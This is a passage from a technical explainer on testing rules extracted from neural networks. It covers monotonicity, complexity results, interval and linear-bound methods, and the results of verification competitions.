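A designer could rule out opposing paths by allowing no negative weights. Wang and colleagues prove that such a network is monotonic if its activation functions never decrease, whatever its biases are. The proof compares two inputs, a and b, where every value in b is at least as large as the corresponding value in a:

1. Multiplying by non-negative weights and adding up preserves the order, so each weighted sum in the first layer is at least as large for b as for a.
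2. Adding the same bias to both sums preserves the order.
3. Applying a non-decreasing activation function preserves it too.
4. The first layer's activations are therefore at least as large for b, and the same argument carries this through every later layer to the output.

Such a network can't compute exclusive-or. Its output would have to rise from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then fall from (1, 0) to (1, 1), but turning an input on can't lower the output. The network can't even approximate exclusive-or with an error below 0.5 everywhere, because its output would have to be above 0.5 at (1, 0) and below 0.5 at (1, 1). Adding units or layers makes no difference. But a large enough network with weights of both signs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy.

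One negative weight can be enough to remove the restriction. The original exclusive-or network has only one negative weight, from h₂ to y. Wang and colleagues make exclusive-or possible in a network with three hidden units by flipping the sign of one output weight.

They also describe other problems that a network without negative weights can't solve, including deciding whether x₁ is greater than x₂ and recognising a closed region, such as the combinations of body temperature and blood pressure that count as normal. Deciding whether x₁ is greater than x₂ requires a negative weight on x₂, but the worst-case test still works because x₁ always pushes the unit up and x₂ always pushes it down. Recognising a normal temperature requires a unit that turns on as the temperature rises and then off again as it rises further. Whether a rise in temperature raises or lowers the unit therefore depends on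 the temperature itself, so no fixed direction is correct.

Rule testing therefore depends on the signs of whole paths. *MonoNet* (2019) shows that a single layer with the usual activation functions is non-decreasing only if none of its weights is negative, but a negative weight in the next layer can cancel the effect of a negative weight in the first. With non-decreasing activation functions, an input is monotonic if all its paths to the output have the same sign. Both inputs to exclusive-or are non-monotonic, so any network that computes it with such functions must have at least one positive and one negative path from each input.

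Sartor and colleagues use path signs to build monotonic networks in which no weight is positive. If the number of layers is even, the negative signs along each path cancel in pairs, so every path is positive. This helps with ReLU, an activation function that returns the net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes, a ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex, so its output can't rise and then level off. With two negative weights, a single ReLU unit can produce this shape: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of non-positive weights are enough for ReLU networks to approximate any monotonic function.

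A network doesn't need opposing paths to represent a monotonic function, although mixing positive and negative weights can make it smaller. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that threshold networks with only non-negative weights can need far more units to approximate some monotonic functions. A non-monotonic function does require opposing paths, so training a network to be monotonic only suits some tasks.

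### Interactions that change the size of an effect and interactions that reverse it

Many interactions don't invalidate the worst-case test. Suppose we change the weight from h₂ to y in the exclusive-or network from −1 to 1, and raise the output's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. The output is now on only if both inputs are on. The effect of x₂ still depends on x₁, because turning on x₂ turns on y only if x₁ is on. But turning on x₂ never turns y off, so x₂ = 0 is always a safe choice when testing a rule for "on".

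The formula x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, illustrates the difference between harmless and harmful interactions. The effect of x₂ on the output is 1 + c·x₁, so c sets the strength of the interaction.

| c | Effect of x₂ when x₁ = 0 | Effect of x₂ when x₁ = 1 | Is x₂ monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
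| −2 | 1 | −1 | no |

With c = −2, this is the continuous version of exclusive-or that Wang and colleagues use in their proof. The effect reverses only when c is below −1. An interaction of 3 is twice as strong as one of −1.5, but it leaves the worst-case test valid because the lowest output always occurs at x₂ = 0. The strength of an interaction is therefore not enough to tell whether the test is valid.

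The effect of a reversal on the test also depends on the rule. With c = −1.5, the effect of x₂ changes sign when x₁ passes 2/3. If a rule fixes x₁ at 0.5, x₂ can only raise the output, so the test works with x₂ labelled as positive. If a rule fixes x₁ at 1, x₂ can only lower the output, and the same label makes the test use the wrong end of x₂'s range. If the rule leaves x₁ free, no single label for x₂ is correct.

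With only two inputs, we can see all this from the formula. In a large network, even showing that an input never reverses its effect can be hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

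## How hard is it to test a rule exactly?

Once someone has found a counterexample to a false rule, anyone can refute the rule by running the network on that example and seeing the conclusion fail. In a monotonic network, one run at the least favourable setting proves a true rule, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every true rule of every network.

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. "Does this rule have a counterexample?" is in NP, because a counterexample is such a proof. "Is this rule true?" always has the opposite answer, so it is in co-NP. A question in co-NP is co-NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other co-NP question into it, so a fast algorithm for one such question would solve them all quickly. Most researchers believe that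 no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this.

Real-valued inputs need more care, since a counterexample might have very long decimals. For ReLU networks, Wurm instead uses a short proof that lists which units are active (have a positive net input) and which of the rule's conditions hold. Once these are fixed, everything that remains is linear, so linear programming can quickly find a matching input or show that there is none. Trying every pattern of active units is therefore an exact test, but 30 hidden units already allow about a billion patterns.

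### Four kinds of rule

Wurm's 2025 preprint covers four kinds of rule.

| Kind | What the precondition restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | single inputs | If x₁ is between 1 and 2, or x₁ is at least 3 and x₂ is between 2 and 5, the first output is at least 1. |
| Oblique | weighted sums of inputs | If x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 and x₁ ≤ x₂, the first output is no larger than the second. |
| M-of-N | how many conditions hold | If exactly one of the two preconditions above holds, the first output is at least 1. |
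| Monotonicity | the change from one input setting to another | If x₁ and x₃ don't fall and x₂ doesn't rise, the second output doesn't fall. |

The rules for Craven's small network were propositional. Some methods extract vague rules, such as "if x₁ and x₃ are big and x₂ is small, the second output is big". Wurm makes such rules precise by stating them as monotonicity rules.

Wurm proves that checking any of these kinds of rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. He also proves matching results for Boolean networks, which use threshold units, binary inputs, and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. Much of the proof shows that one kind of rule is a special case of another. A limit on one input is also a limit on a weighted sum, so every propositional rule is oblique, and every oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with a single condition.

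A monotonicity rule compares two runs of the network, so it doesn't fit the usual form. Wurm places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. The rule then has an ordinary precondition, that the second setting is at least as high as the first, and an ordinary conclusion, that the second output is at least as high as the first. Checking monotonicity is therefore no harder than checking an oblique rule on a network twice the size.

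### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proofs start from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, F = (a or b) and (not a or not b) is satisfiable. It is exclusive-or again, true when exactly one of a and b is true. Adding the clauses (a or not b) and (not a or b) makes the formula unsatisfiable, because no setting makes all four clauses true.

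A ReLU network can compute any such formula. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, build one from two parts. If every input is 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "x₁ and … and xₙ". "Or" follows from these two. For F, the parts simplify to one hidden unit per clause, which is on only when its clause is false:

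- h₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- y = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

The output y is 1 if F is true and 0 if it is false. Each additional clause adds one hidden unit, so the network is about the same size as the formula.

The rule that y is always off has an empty precondition, so every input is free. Any setting that makes F true is a counterexample, so the rule is true exactly when F is unsatisfiable. A fast test for this rule would therefore also be a fast test of whether any given formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

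This simple network can fail when inputs lie between 0 and 1. With all four clauses and a = b = 0.5, every hidden unit outputs 0 and y is 1, although the formula is unsatisfiable. Wurm prevents this by replacing each input x with two values, 2x − 1 for "x is true" and 1 − 2x for "x is false", and limiting both to the range from 0 to 1. At least one of the two is always 0, so no input can count as both partly true and partly false. The output then reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfiable.

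Wurm's proof for propositional rules of Boolean networks uses F as the precondition and adds a conclusion that can never hold, so the rule is true only if F is unsatisfiable, whatever the network does. This proof is less informative because all the difficulty is in the rule, and extracted rules seldom have such complicated preconditions. The argument with the empty precondition is more relevant because it puts the difficulty in the network. It also works for Boolean networks, since they can compute any logical formula.

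### Checking whether the worst-case test applies

If we knew that a network was monotonic, we could use the worst-case test. But Wurm's second reduction shows that checking whether a network is monotonic can be as hard as testing a rule.

Checking a network for monotonicity, meaning that turning on an input never turns the output off, can require deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. Suppose the network computes a formula F on binary inputs. If F is true when every input is 1, it is satisfiable. If F is false there, it is satisfiable exactly when the network is not monotonic. This is because if F is true at some other setting, turning on the remaining inputs one at a time must turn the output off at some step, and if F is unsatisfiable, the output is always off. Exclusive-or, for example, is false at (1, 1) but true at (1, 0), so turning on the second input at (1, 0) turns the output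 off.

The 2025 preprint only sketches this step for ReLU networks, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives a full proof. The proof starts with a network g(z) that is 0 everywhere if F is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 somewhere if F is satisfiable. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and makes the output ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is 0 everywhere, so is the output, but if g(z) is positive for some z, raising t from 0 lowers the output there. The output is therefore non-decreasing in t if and only if F is unsatisfiable.

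This shows that it is hard to confirm a proposed direction. It leaves open whether it is hard to find out if t has a fixed direction at all, because t can only lower the output in this network. To cover that case, let the output be ReLU(g(z) − |2t − 1|), which a ReLU network can also compute. If F is satisfiable, some z has g(z) = 1, and for that z the output rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as t goes to 1. If F is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0. So the output is monotonic in t only if F is unsatisfiable.

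Checking monotonicity also matters outside rule extraction. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, regulation in credit scoring and insurance pricing requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. The paper also shows that checking monotonicity is harder still for networks with the usual smooth activation functions, such as the logistic function. The check is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers, which researchers believe is harder than any problem in co-NP.

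*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) works mainly with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions. It checks monotonicity by solving an optimisation problem that searches for an input where monotonicity is violated. For smooth functions, it substitutes piecewise-linear upper bounds. A check on these bounds can prove that a network is monotonic, but it can also fail on a monotonic network if the bounds are too loose.

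### Sets of rules

Wurm also considers whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey all of them. No network could obey both of the contradictory rules in the previous section, "x₁ = 1, so y is on" and "x₁ = 1, so y is off". Checking consistency is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, even though it doesn't involve any particular network. For monotonicity rules it is trivial, because a network with a constant output obeys all of them.

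Wurm also proves that no finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, however extracted, can fully determine a ReLU network unless its output is constant. He finds a small box of inputs where the output varies but each rule's precondition is either true everywhere or false everywhere. He then builds a new network that shifts inputs slightly within the box before passing them to the old one. The new network computes a different function, but every output it gives inside the box is one that the old network also gave there, so it satisfies the same rules. This result applies to exact numerical outputs, but rules about the predicted class can still cover everything, because the class doesn't change with every small change in the output.

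### The shortest rule for one decision

Many people want a rule that explains a single decision. Barceló and colleagues define a sufficient reason as a set of the input's values that guarantees the network's decision, whatever the other values are. It is a rule whose precondition comes from one input. They compare a single unit with multilayer ReLU networks on four questions about binary inputs.

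| Question | Single unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | fast | co-NP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer values guarantee it? | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing k or fewer inputs reverse it? | fast | NP-complete |
| How many settings of the free inputs turn the output on? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a single unit, Barceló and colleagues answer the first question with the worst-case test. To find the shortest sufficient reason, they rank the input's values by how strongly they support the decision and add them in that order until the test succeeds. For the earlier four-input unit and an input with a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0, this gives "a = 1, b = 1, c = 0", one of the three shortest rules already listed.

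This ranking doesn't work in a multilayer network, where the support one value gives can depend on the others. The second question is then harder than an ordinary rule test. Just checking a proposed short set of values is already co-NP-complete. Deciding whether some choice works against every possible response is a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, and researchers believe the hardest problems in that class are harder than anything in NP or co-NP.

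The last row concerns a class of counting problems called #P. Counting the free settings that agree with a rule is hard even for a single unit. The worst-case test only checks whether all the free settings agree, so calculating a rule's exact fidelity over all inputs can be hard even when testing the rule is easy. A fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as we like for a single unit, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks.

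### Removing unnecessary conditions

A less ambitious aim is to find a minimal explanation, which is a sufficient reason with no unnecessary conditions but not necessarily the shortest one. The procedure in the student-grade example finds a minimal explanation for a monotonic classifier.

For classifiers in general, Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, cite earlier work reporting that a program can find an abductive explanation with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. The program can follow the same procedure, but use the solver to search for a counterexample at each step instead of running the classifier twice. An input with 20 values needs 20 calls, and each call is a full rule test that may be slow.

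The solver, unlike the worst-case test, can also respect known constraints on the inputs, such as one letter per position in DNA. But constraints make some explanations redundant. Suppose a classifier is on for anyone who is female or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "female" and "pregnant" are both minimal explanations, but "female" covers every case that "pregnant" does and more. Cooper and Amgoud want to keep only the broadest explanations, and they show that finding one is much harder than finding an ordinary minimal explanation.

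### Are trained networks hard to test?

A particular trained network may still be easy to test, because co-NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. The proofs use networks constructed to encode logical formulas, and nobody would train such networks.

Marques-Silva (2022) argues in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that such problems are hardly ever intractable in practice. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, he cites work in which exact explanations were faster to compute than heuristic ones. This is good evidence that co-NP-complete problems can be solved in practice, but the random forest results may not carry over to neural networks, and a formula's size is a poor predictor of solving time.

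*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, shows that exact testing can remain hard even when random noise keeps a network's weights from lining up exactly. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then changes every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, no exact test has a polynomial average running time for every network the adversary might choose. This is true even with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden unit.

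The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or so contradictory that every assignment of the variables violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network's highest output differs between the two cases. This difference and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but the difference stays larger. With m clauses, the probability that noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

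Exact testing is also hard for narrow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking whether the output stays in an allowed range for every permitted input is co-NP-complete even for ReLU networks of width 4.

These results concern networks chosen to be difficult. Soltanalian says that his theorem doesn't predict how long it takes to test networks trained on real data. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks that are monotonic, have few inputs or have few unstable units. A unit is unstable if it can be either active or inactive on the inputs being considered. If a network has 1,000 hidden units but only 10 are unstable on the inputs that a rule covers, there are at most 1,024 patterns of active and inactive units to try. Adding conditions to a rule's precondition narrows the range of inputs and can make more units stable, so a long rule may be easier to test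 than a short one in the same network.

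## Can bounds on activations prove a rule without knowing the direction of each input?

Exact tests can take too long, and the worst-case test needs a fixed direction for every free input. Another approach is to calculate a range that the output can't leave. If every value in that range agrees with the rule's conclusion, the rule is true regardless of how each input affects the output.

### A range for every unit

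The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. For each hidden unit, it finds the lowest possible net input in the same way as the worst-case test, and the highest by taking the opposite end of each free input's range. If the activation function is monotonic, applying it to these two numbers gives the range of the unit's activation. These ranges are the input ranges for the next layer.

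The calculation doesn't need each input to have a single direction, because it can use the upper end of an input's range for one hidden unit and the lower end for another. In the exclusive-or network, when x₁ = 1, h₁ is always on but h₂ may be on or off, so h₁ − h₂ may be 1 or 0. The calculation therefore can't prove the false rule that y is on whenever x₁ = 1, which the worst-case test accepted because x₂ had the wrong label.

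However, the ranges can be too wide. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are logistic units that both output 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x between −10 and 10, and y is on if h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5. The two activations are always equal, so y is never on. But each activation ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, so the calculated difference can be almost 1. That number comes from combining h₁ at x = 10 with h₂ at x = −10.

The calculated range is exact if all the paths from each free input to the output have the same sign. The lowest output then requires the same end of an input's range at every hidden unit, so a single input setting produces it. The range is less precise when paths of opposite sign start from the same input, which is also when the worst-case test can fail. Unlike a failure of that test, a range that is too wide can't make a false rule pass, though it can leave a true rule unproven.

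### Assuming a counterexample and looking for a contradiction

Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gets tighter ranges by also using the rule's conclusion. His method, validity interval analysis, supposes that a counterexample exists and works out what the activations would have to be:

1. Give every unit an interval. The precondition sets the intervals of the inputs, and the other units start with 0 to 1, the full range of the logistic function.
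2. Add the negation of the conclusion. If the rule says that the output is above 0.5, the output's interval becomes 0 to 0.5.
3. Go forwards. For each unit, find the lowest and highest net input that the current intervals allow, and tighten its interval to match.
4. Go backwards. For each unit in the layer before, find the lowest and highest activation that the current intervals allow, and tighten its interval too.
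5. Repeat this for every layer until nothing changes. If the intervals contradict each other at any point, there is no counterexample and the rule is true.

Thrun uses linear programming for steps 3 and 4, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum when all the restrictions on the variables are limits on weighted sums. An interval for a unit's activation doesn't qualify, because the activation function is curved. But if the function is monotonic, we can convert the interval into one for the net input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. For a logistic unit, for example, an activation of at least 0.5 means a net input of at least 0.

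Validity interval analysis needs monotonic activation functions. If the activation function rose and then fell, a single activation interval could correspond to two separate ranges of net input, and a linear program can't express a choice between two ranges. The inputs don't have to be monotonic, because the weights can have any signs and each calculation finds its own least favourable values.

The backward step solves the example with two identical units. The rule is that y is always off, so its negation is that h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5. Since h₂ can't be below 0, h₁ must be at least 0.5, and since h₁ can't be above 1, h₂ must be at most 0.5. The first condition requires x to be at least 0 and the second requires it to be at most 0, so x must be 0. Both activations are then 0.5 and their difference is 0, which contradicts the negation, so the rule is true.

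Sometimes a proof takes several rounds. If y is on when the difference is at least 0.2, each round narrows the range of x, which narrows the ranges of the activations for the next round.

| Round | h₁ must be at least | h₂ must be at most | Values left for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.39 to 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 to 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |

The same reasoning proves a true rule that the unit-by-unit test rejected earlier. In that network, y always equals x₁. If x₁ = 1 and y is off, both hidden units must be off. But h₁ is off only if x₂ is below 0.5, and h₂ only if x₂ is above 0.5, so they can't both be off.

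### When no contradiction appears

If the intervals stop shrinking without a contradiction, we don't know whether the rule is true. There may be a counterexample, or the intervals may be too wide to rule one out.

Adding a second pair of identical units to the example shows this. Suppose all four hidden units output the same logistic function of x, and y is on if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ is at least 0.5. The sum is always 0, so y is still never on. But the inequality alone now allows h₁ to be 0 if h₃ is 1 and the other two are 0, and h₂ to be 1 if h₁ and h₃ are 1 and h₄ is 0. Each of the four activations can take any value between 0 and 1 for some choice of the other three, so none of the intervals shrinks and the method stops at once without proving the rule.

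The method misses the proof because it analyses one layer of weights at a time. The first layer shows that all four activations come from the same x, and the second shows what their sum has to be, but the method passes only a separate interval for each activation between the two. Thrun recognised that this makes the method too cautious and can cause it to miss correct rules. He suggested analysing several layers together with non-linear optimisation, but warned that efficient versions of this analysis might produce rules that don't describe the network accurately.

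### How many rules does it take to cover a network?

Thrun tested his method on a five-joint robot arm mounted on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would push the tip of the arm into the table, so he wanted rules that separate safe positions from unsafe ones. He trained a network with five hidden units on 8,192 examples to calculate the tip's position from the joint angles.

To find a rule, Thrun started from a random combination of angles that no earlier rule covered. A rule that applies only to that point is trivially true, so he widened the range of each angle in small steps, using validity interval analysis to check that the wider rule still held. He also describes the opposite search, which starts from the most general rules, such as "everything is safe", and splits any rule it can't prove into narrower ones.

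One of the rules started from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°. It classifies the arm as safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. The method removed eight of the ten original limits, and the resulting rule covered 17.1% of all possible positions. Rules that started close to the boundary between safe and unsafe were much narrower.

| Rules extracted | Average share covered by each rule | Share covered in total |
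|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space. This doesn't fit his table, where the first 100 rules cover only 47.8%, unless the 11 are the most general rules from a larger set. Later rules add much less coverage, and the last 9,000 together added only 22.8 percentage points. No finite number of these rules could cover everything, because each one describes a box and the boundary is curved.

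He listed speed as another limitation, since each proof needs many runs of linear programming and a search needs many proofs, though the intervals settled reasonably quickly in his experiments. He was more doubtful that every network can be described by compact and accurate rules, writing that "neural networks are their own best description".

*A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, 2003) describes a later method that uses only the forward calculation. It starts from a single point and adjusts the ends of each input's range by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce an error. The goal is a box in which the chosen class's output is always above 0.5 and every other output is always below 0.5. Because the forward ranges are never too narrow, any box that meets this goal gives a true rule.

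The number of rules varied enormously. For one network trained on data about liver disorders, 64 rules covered all of the random test points. For networks trained on an artificial problem called MONK1, an average of 47,211 rules covered only about 81% of the input space, although the problem has just 432 distinct examples. Proofs that need little computation don't help much if it takes tens of thousands of rules to describe a small network. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also search for uncovered points on a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they limited their tests to problems with at most six.

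### Keeping track of shared inputs

Researchers now usually study the testing problem separately from rule extraction and call it neural network verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a precondition and a conclusion, then tries to prove the rule or find a counterexample. Many verifiers replace the separate intervals with bounds that are linear in the original inputs.

For example, suppose the four hidden units are ReLU units that all output ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The output is again on if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ is at least 0.5. With separate intervals, each activation ranges from 0 to 1, so the sum could be as high as 2. But for these values of x, ReLU(x) is never above the line 0.5x + 0.5 and never below the line 0.5x. Using the upper line for h₁ and h₃ and the lower line for h₂ and h₄ gives:

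h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ ≤ 2(0.5x + 0.5) − 2(0.5x) = 1

The terms in x cancel because the bounds account for all four units receiving the same input. This lowers the highest possible sum from 2 to 1, which is still too high to prove the rule.

Any line ax with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(x), but the choice of slope affects how tight the bounds are. With a slope of 0, the sum's upper bound would be x + 1, which can be as high as 2 and so is no better than the bound from intervals. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds in small steps.

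We can finish the proof by considering two cases. If x is at least 0, all four units output x and the sum is 0. If x is negative, all four output 0 and the sum is again 0. The output is off in both cases, so the rule is true.

Verifiers automate this with a method called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes a typical version. The program keeps a list of unsettled cases, which at first contains only the original problem. For each case, it looks for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it calculates a bound. If the bound proves the case, the program removes that case from the list. If not, it picks a ReLU unit and splits the case in two, one where the unit is active and one where it isn't. The rule is proved once the list is empty.

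At worst, the program tries every pattern of active units, but with tight bounds it can decide a case long before it has split every unit.

Some verifiers also use exact solvers. Mixed-integer programming, which α,β-CROWN uses for smaller networks, represents the state of each ReLU unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1. NeuralSAT uses a method from SAT solvers to learn from combinations of cases that it has ruled out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, whose developers say that it will always settle a rule for a ReLU network if it has enough time. In practice, users have to set a time limit, so a verifier can return true, false or unknown.

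### What can current verifiers prove?

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a rule and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (93.8%), proving 1,982 rules and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the groups of problems.

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
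|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logical formulas written as ReLU networks | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Images, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

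The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each has five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first tested rules on these networks, some tests took days and others never finished. Three verifiers have now settled all 186 tests within a limit of about two minutes each.

Combining linear bounds with splitting the input ranges into smaller boxes proved all 139 true rules, more than either technique did without the other. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54. Agate, which uses splitting with simple intervals, proved 85. The comparison is rough because the programs ran on different hardware and differ in other ways.

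The second row of the table is closely related to the hardness proofs in the previous section. The organisers turned random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables into ReLU networks, and four verifiers settled all 100 problems. So being able to encode a hard problem doesn't make every such network hard to test. However, these formulas are far smaller than those SAT solvers routinely handle.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those for the much smaller vision transformers. This is partly because of how the organisers and participants chose the problems. They removed the transformer problems that a simple linear-bound method could prove easily, and the VGG16 problems include some where only a single pixel can change.

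Most of the image problems also have very narrow preconditions. Under a typical rule, the predicted class stays the same as long as no pixel moves by more than 1/255 of its full range. Extracted rules often leave inputs free, which makes many more units unstable and the bounds much looser. A verifier that can prove a rule about small changes to one image therefore may not be able to prove a general rule for the same network.

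Another group of problems, in a separate track, tested whether ACAS Xu networks obeyed 50 monotonicity rules. Verifiers can test these rules by comparing two copies of a network, as Wurm proposed. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues don't explain how the proposers chose the rules, so we can't infer from this result how common non-monotonic inputs are. But anyone who had used the worst-case test with the directions proposed in these rules would have relied on a false assumption.

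### Can we trust a verifier's proofs?

A verifier's claim that no counterexample exists is only as reliable as the verifier. The competition recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from a verifier called nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. Agate's developer blames its total partly on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer rules, far more than any other verifier. But the proposers had already removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. It may well have proved more rules than the other verifiers, but its score alone is weak evidence of this.

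To test for such errors, the organisers included 60 problems, some with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches struggle to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on these problems and α,β-CROWN received one. A proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on the software. A long-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

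### Using verifiers to extract explanations

A verifier can also help find rules by replacing the SAT solver in the procedure that frees one input at a time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses verifiers this way to find minimal explanations of a network's predictions.

The rules are usually weaker than those in earlier sections, because they hold only while the free inputs stay within a limited distance of their original values. For an image, a rule might be that the network will still recognise the same digit if certain pixels stay fixed and no other pixel changes by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

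Even with a limit of 60 seconds per pixel, testing the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit one at a time could take 13 hours. De Palma and colleagues report that explanations with no unnecessary inputs have been found only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units. When they tried the usual method on networks with about 230,000 ReLU units, it found no counterexamples after several hours per image. The resulting rules were still guaranteed, but they fixed so many pixels that they explained very little.

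The problem is what to do when the verifier runs out of time. The usual method fixes that input, just as if it had found a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the inputs into three groups:

- Invariants are inputs that the verifier has proved can all change together without altering the prediction.
- Counterfactuals are inputs for which it has found a change in the prediction.
- Unknowns are inputs for which it ran out of time.

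The method also lets the unknowns change in later tests. This gives the verifier more ways to change the prediction, so counterexamples are easier to find. For one handwritten digit, the new explanation highlighted a small group of pixels that suggested how the digit could be changed into another.

Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by testing groups of inputs together. If it can't prove that a group is safe to free, it halves the group and tries again. Once it reaches a single input that it can't free, it tests the rest one at a time. It begins with the inputs that seem to matter least, judging by their individual bounds, and it reuses the case splits from earlier proofs.

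A counterfactual is an input that can help to change the prediction when the unknowns change as well, so a guaranteed rule doesn't always have to fix it. In an example with nine inputs from a breast cancer dataset, the usual method fixed inputs 6, 7 and 9 and proved that the other six could change together. The new method put input 7 among the unknowns and inputs 6, 8 and 9 among the counterfactuals. Input 8 was unnecessary in the first explanation but a counterfactual in the second because the new method also let input 7 change.

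## Can a network be divided or constrained so that the worst-case test works again?

A single unit with fixed weights responds to each of its direct inputs in one direction. The worst-case test is therefore exact for every threshold unit, even in a network that computes exclusive-or. This suggests dividing the network into units, extracting rules from each, and then combining the rules.

### Joining the rules of single units

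In the original exclusive-or network, h₁ is on if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1, and h₂ is off if x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0. The output y is on if h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives four combinations:

- x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0
- x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0
- x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0
- x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 0

The first and last are impossible. Under the other two, y is on if x₁ is on and x₂ is off, or if x₂ is on and x₁ is off, which is exactly what the network computes. We didn't have to decide whether x₂ raises or lowers y, but we needed rules for when h₂ is off as well as for when h₁ is on, because h₂ has a negative weight to the output.

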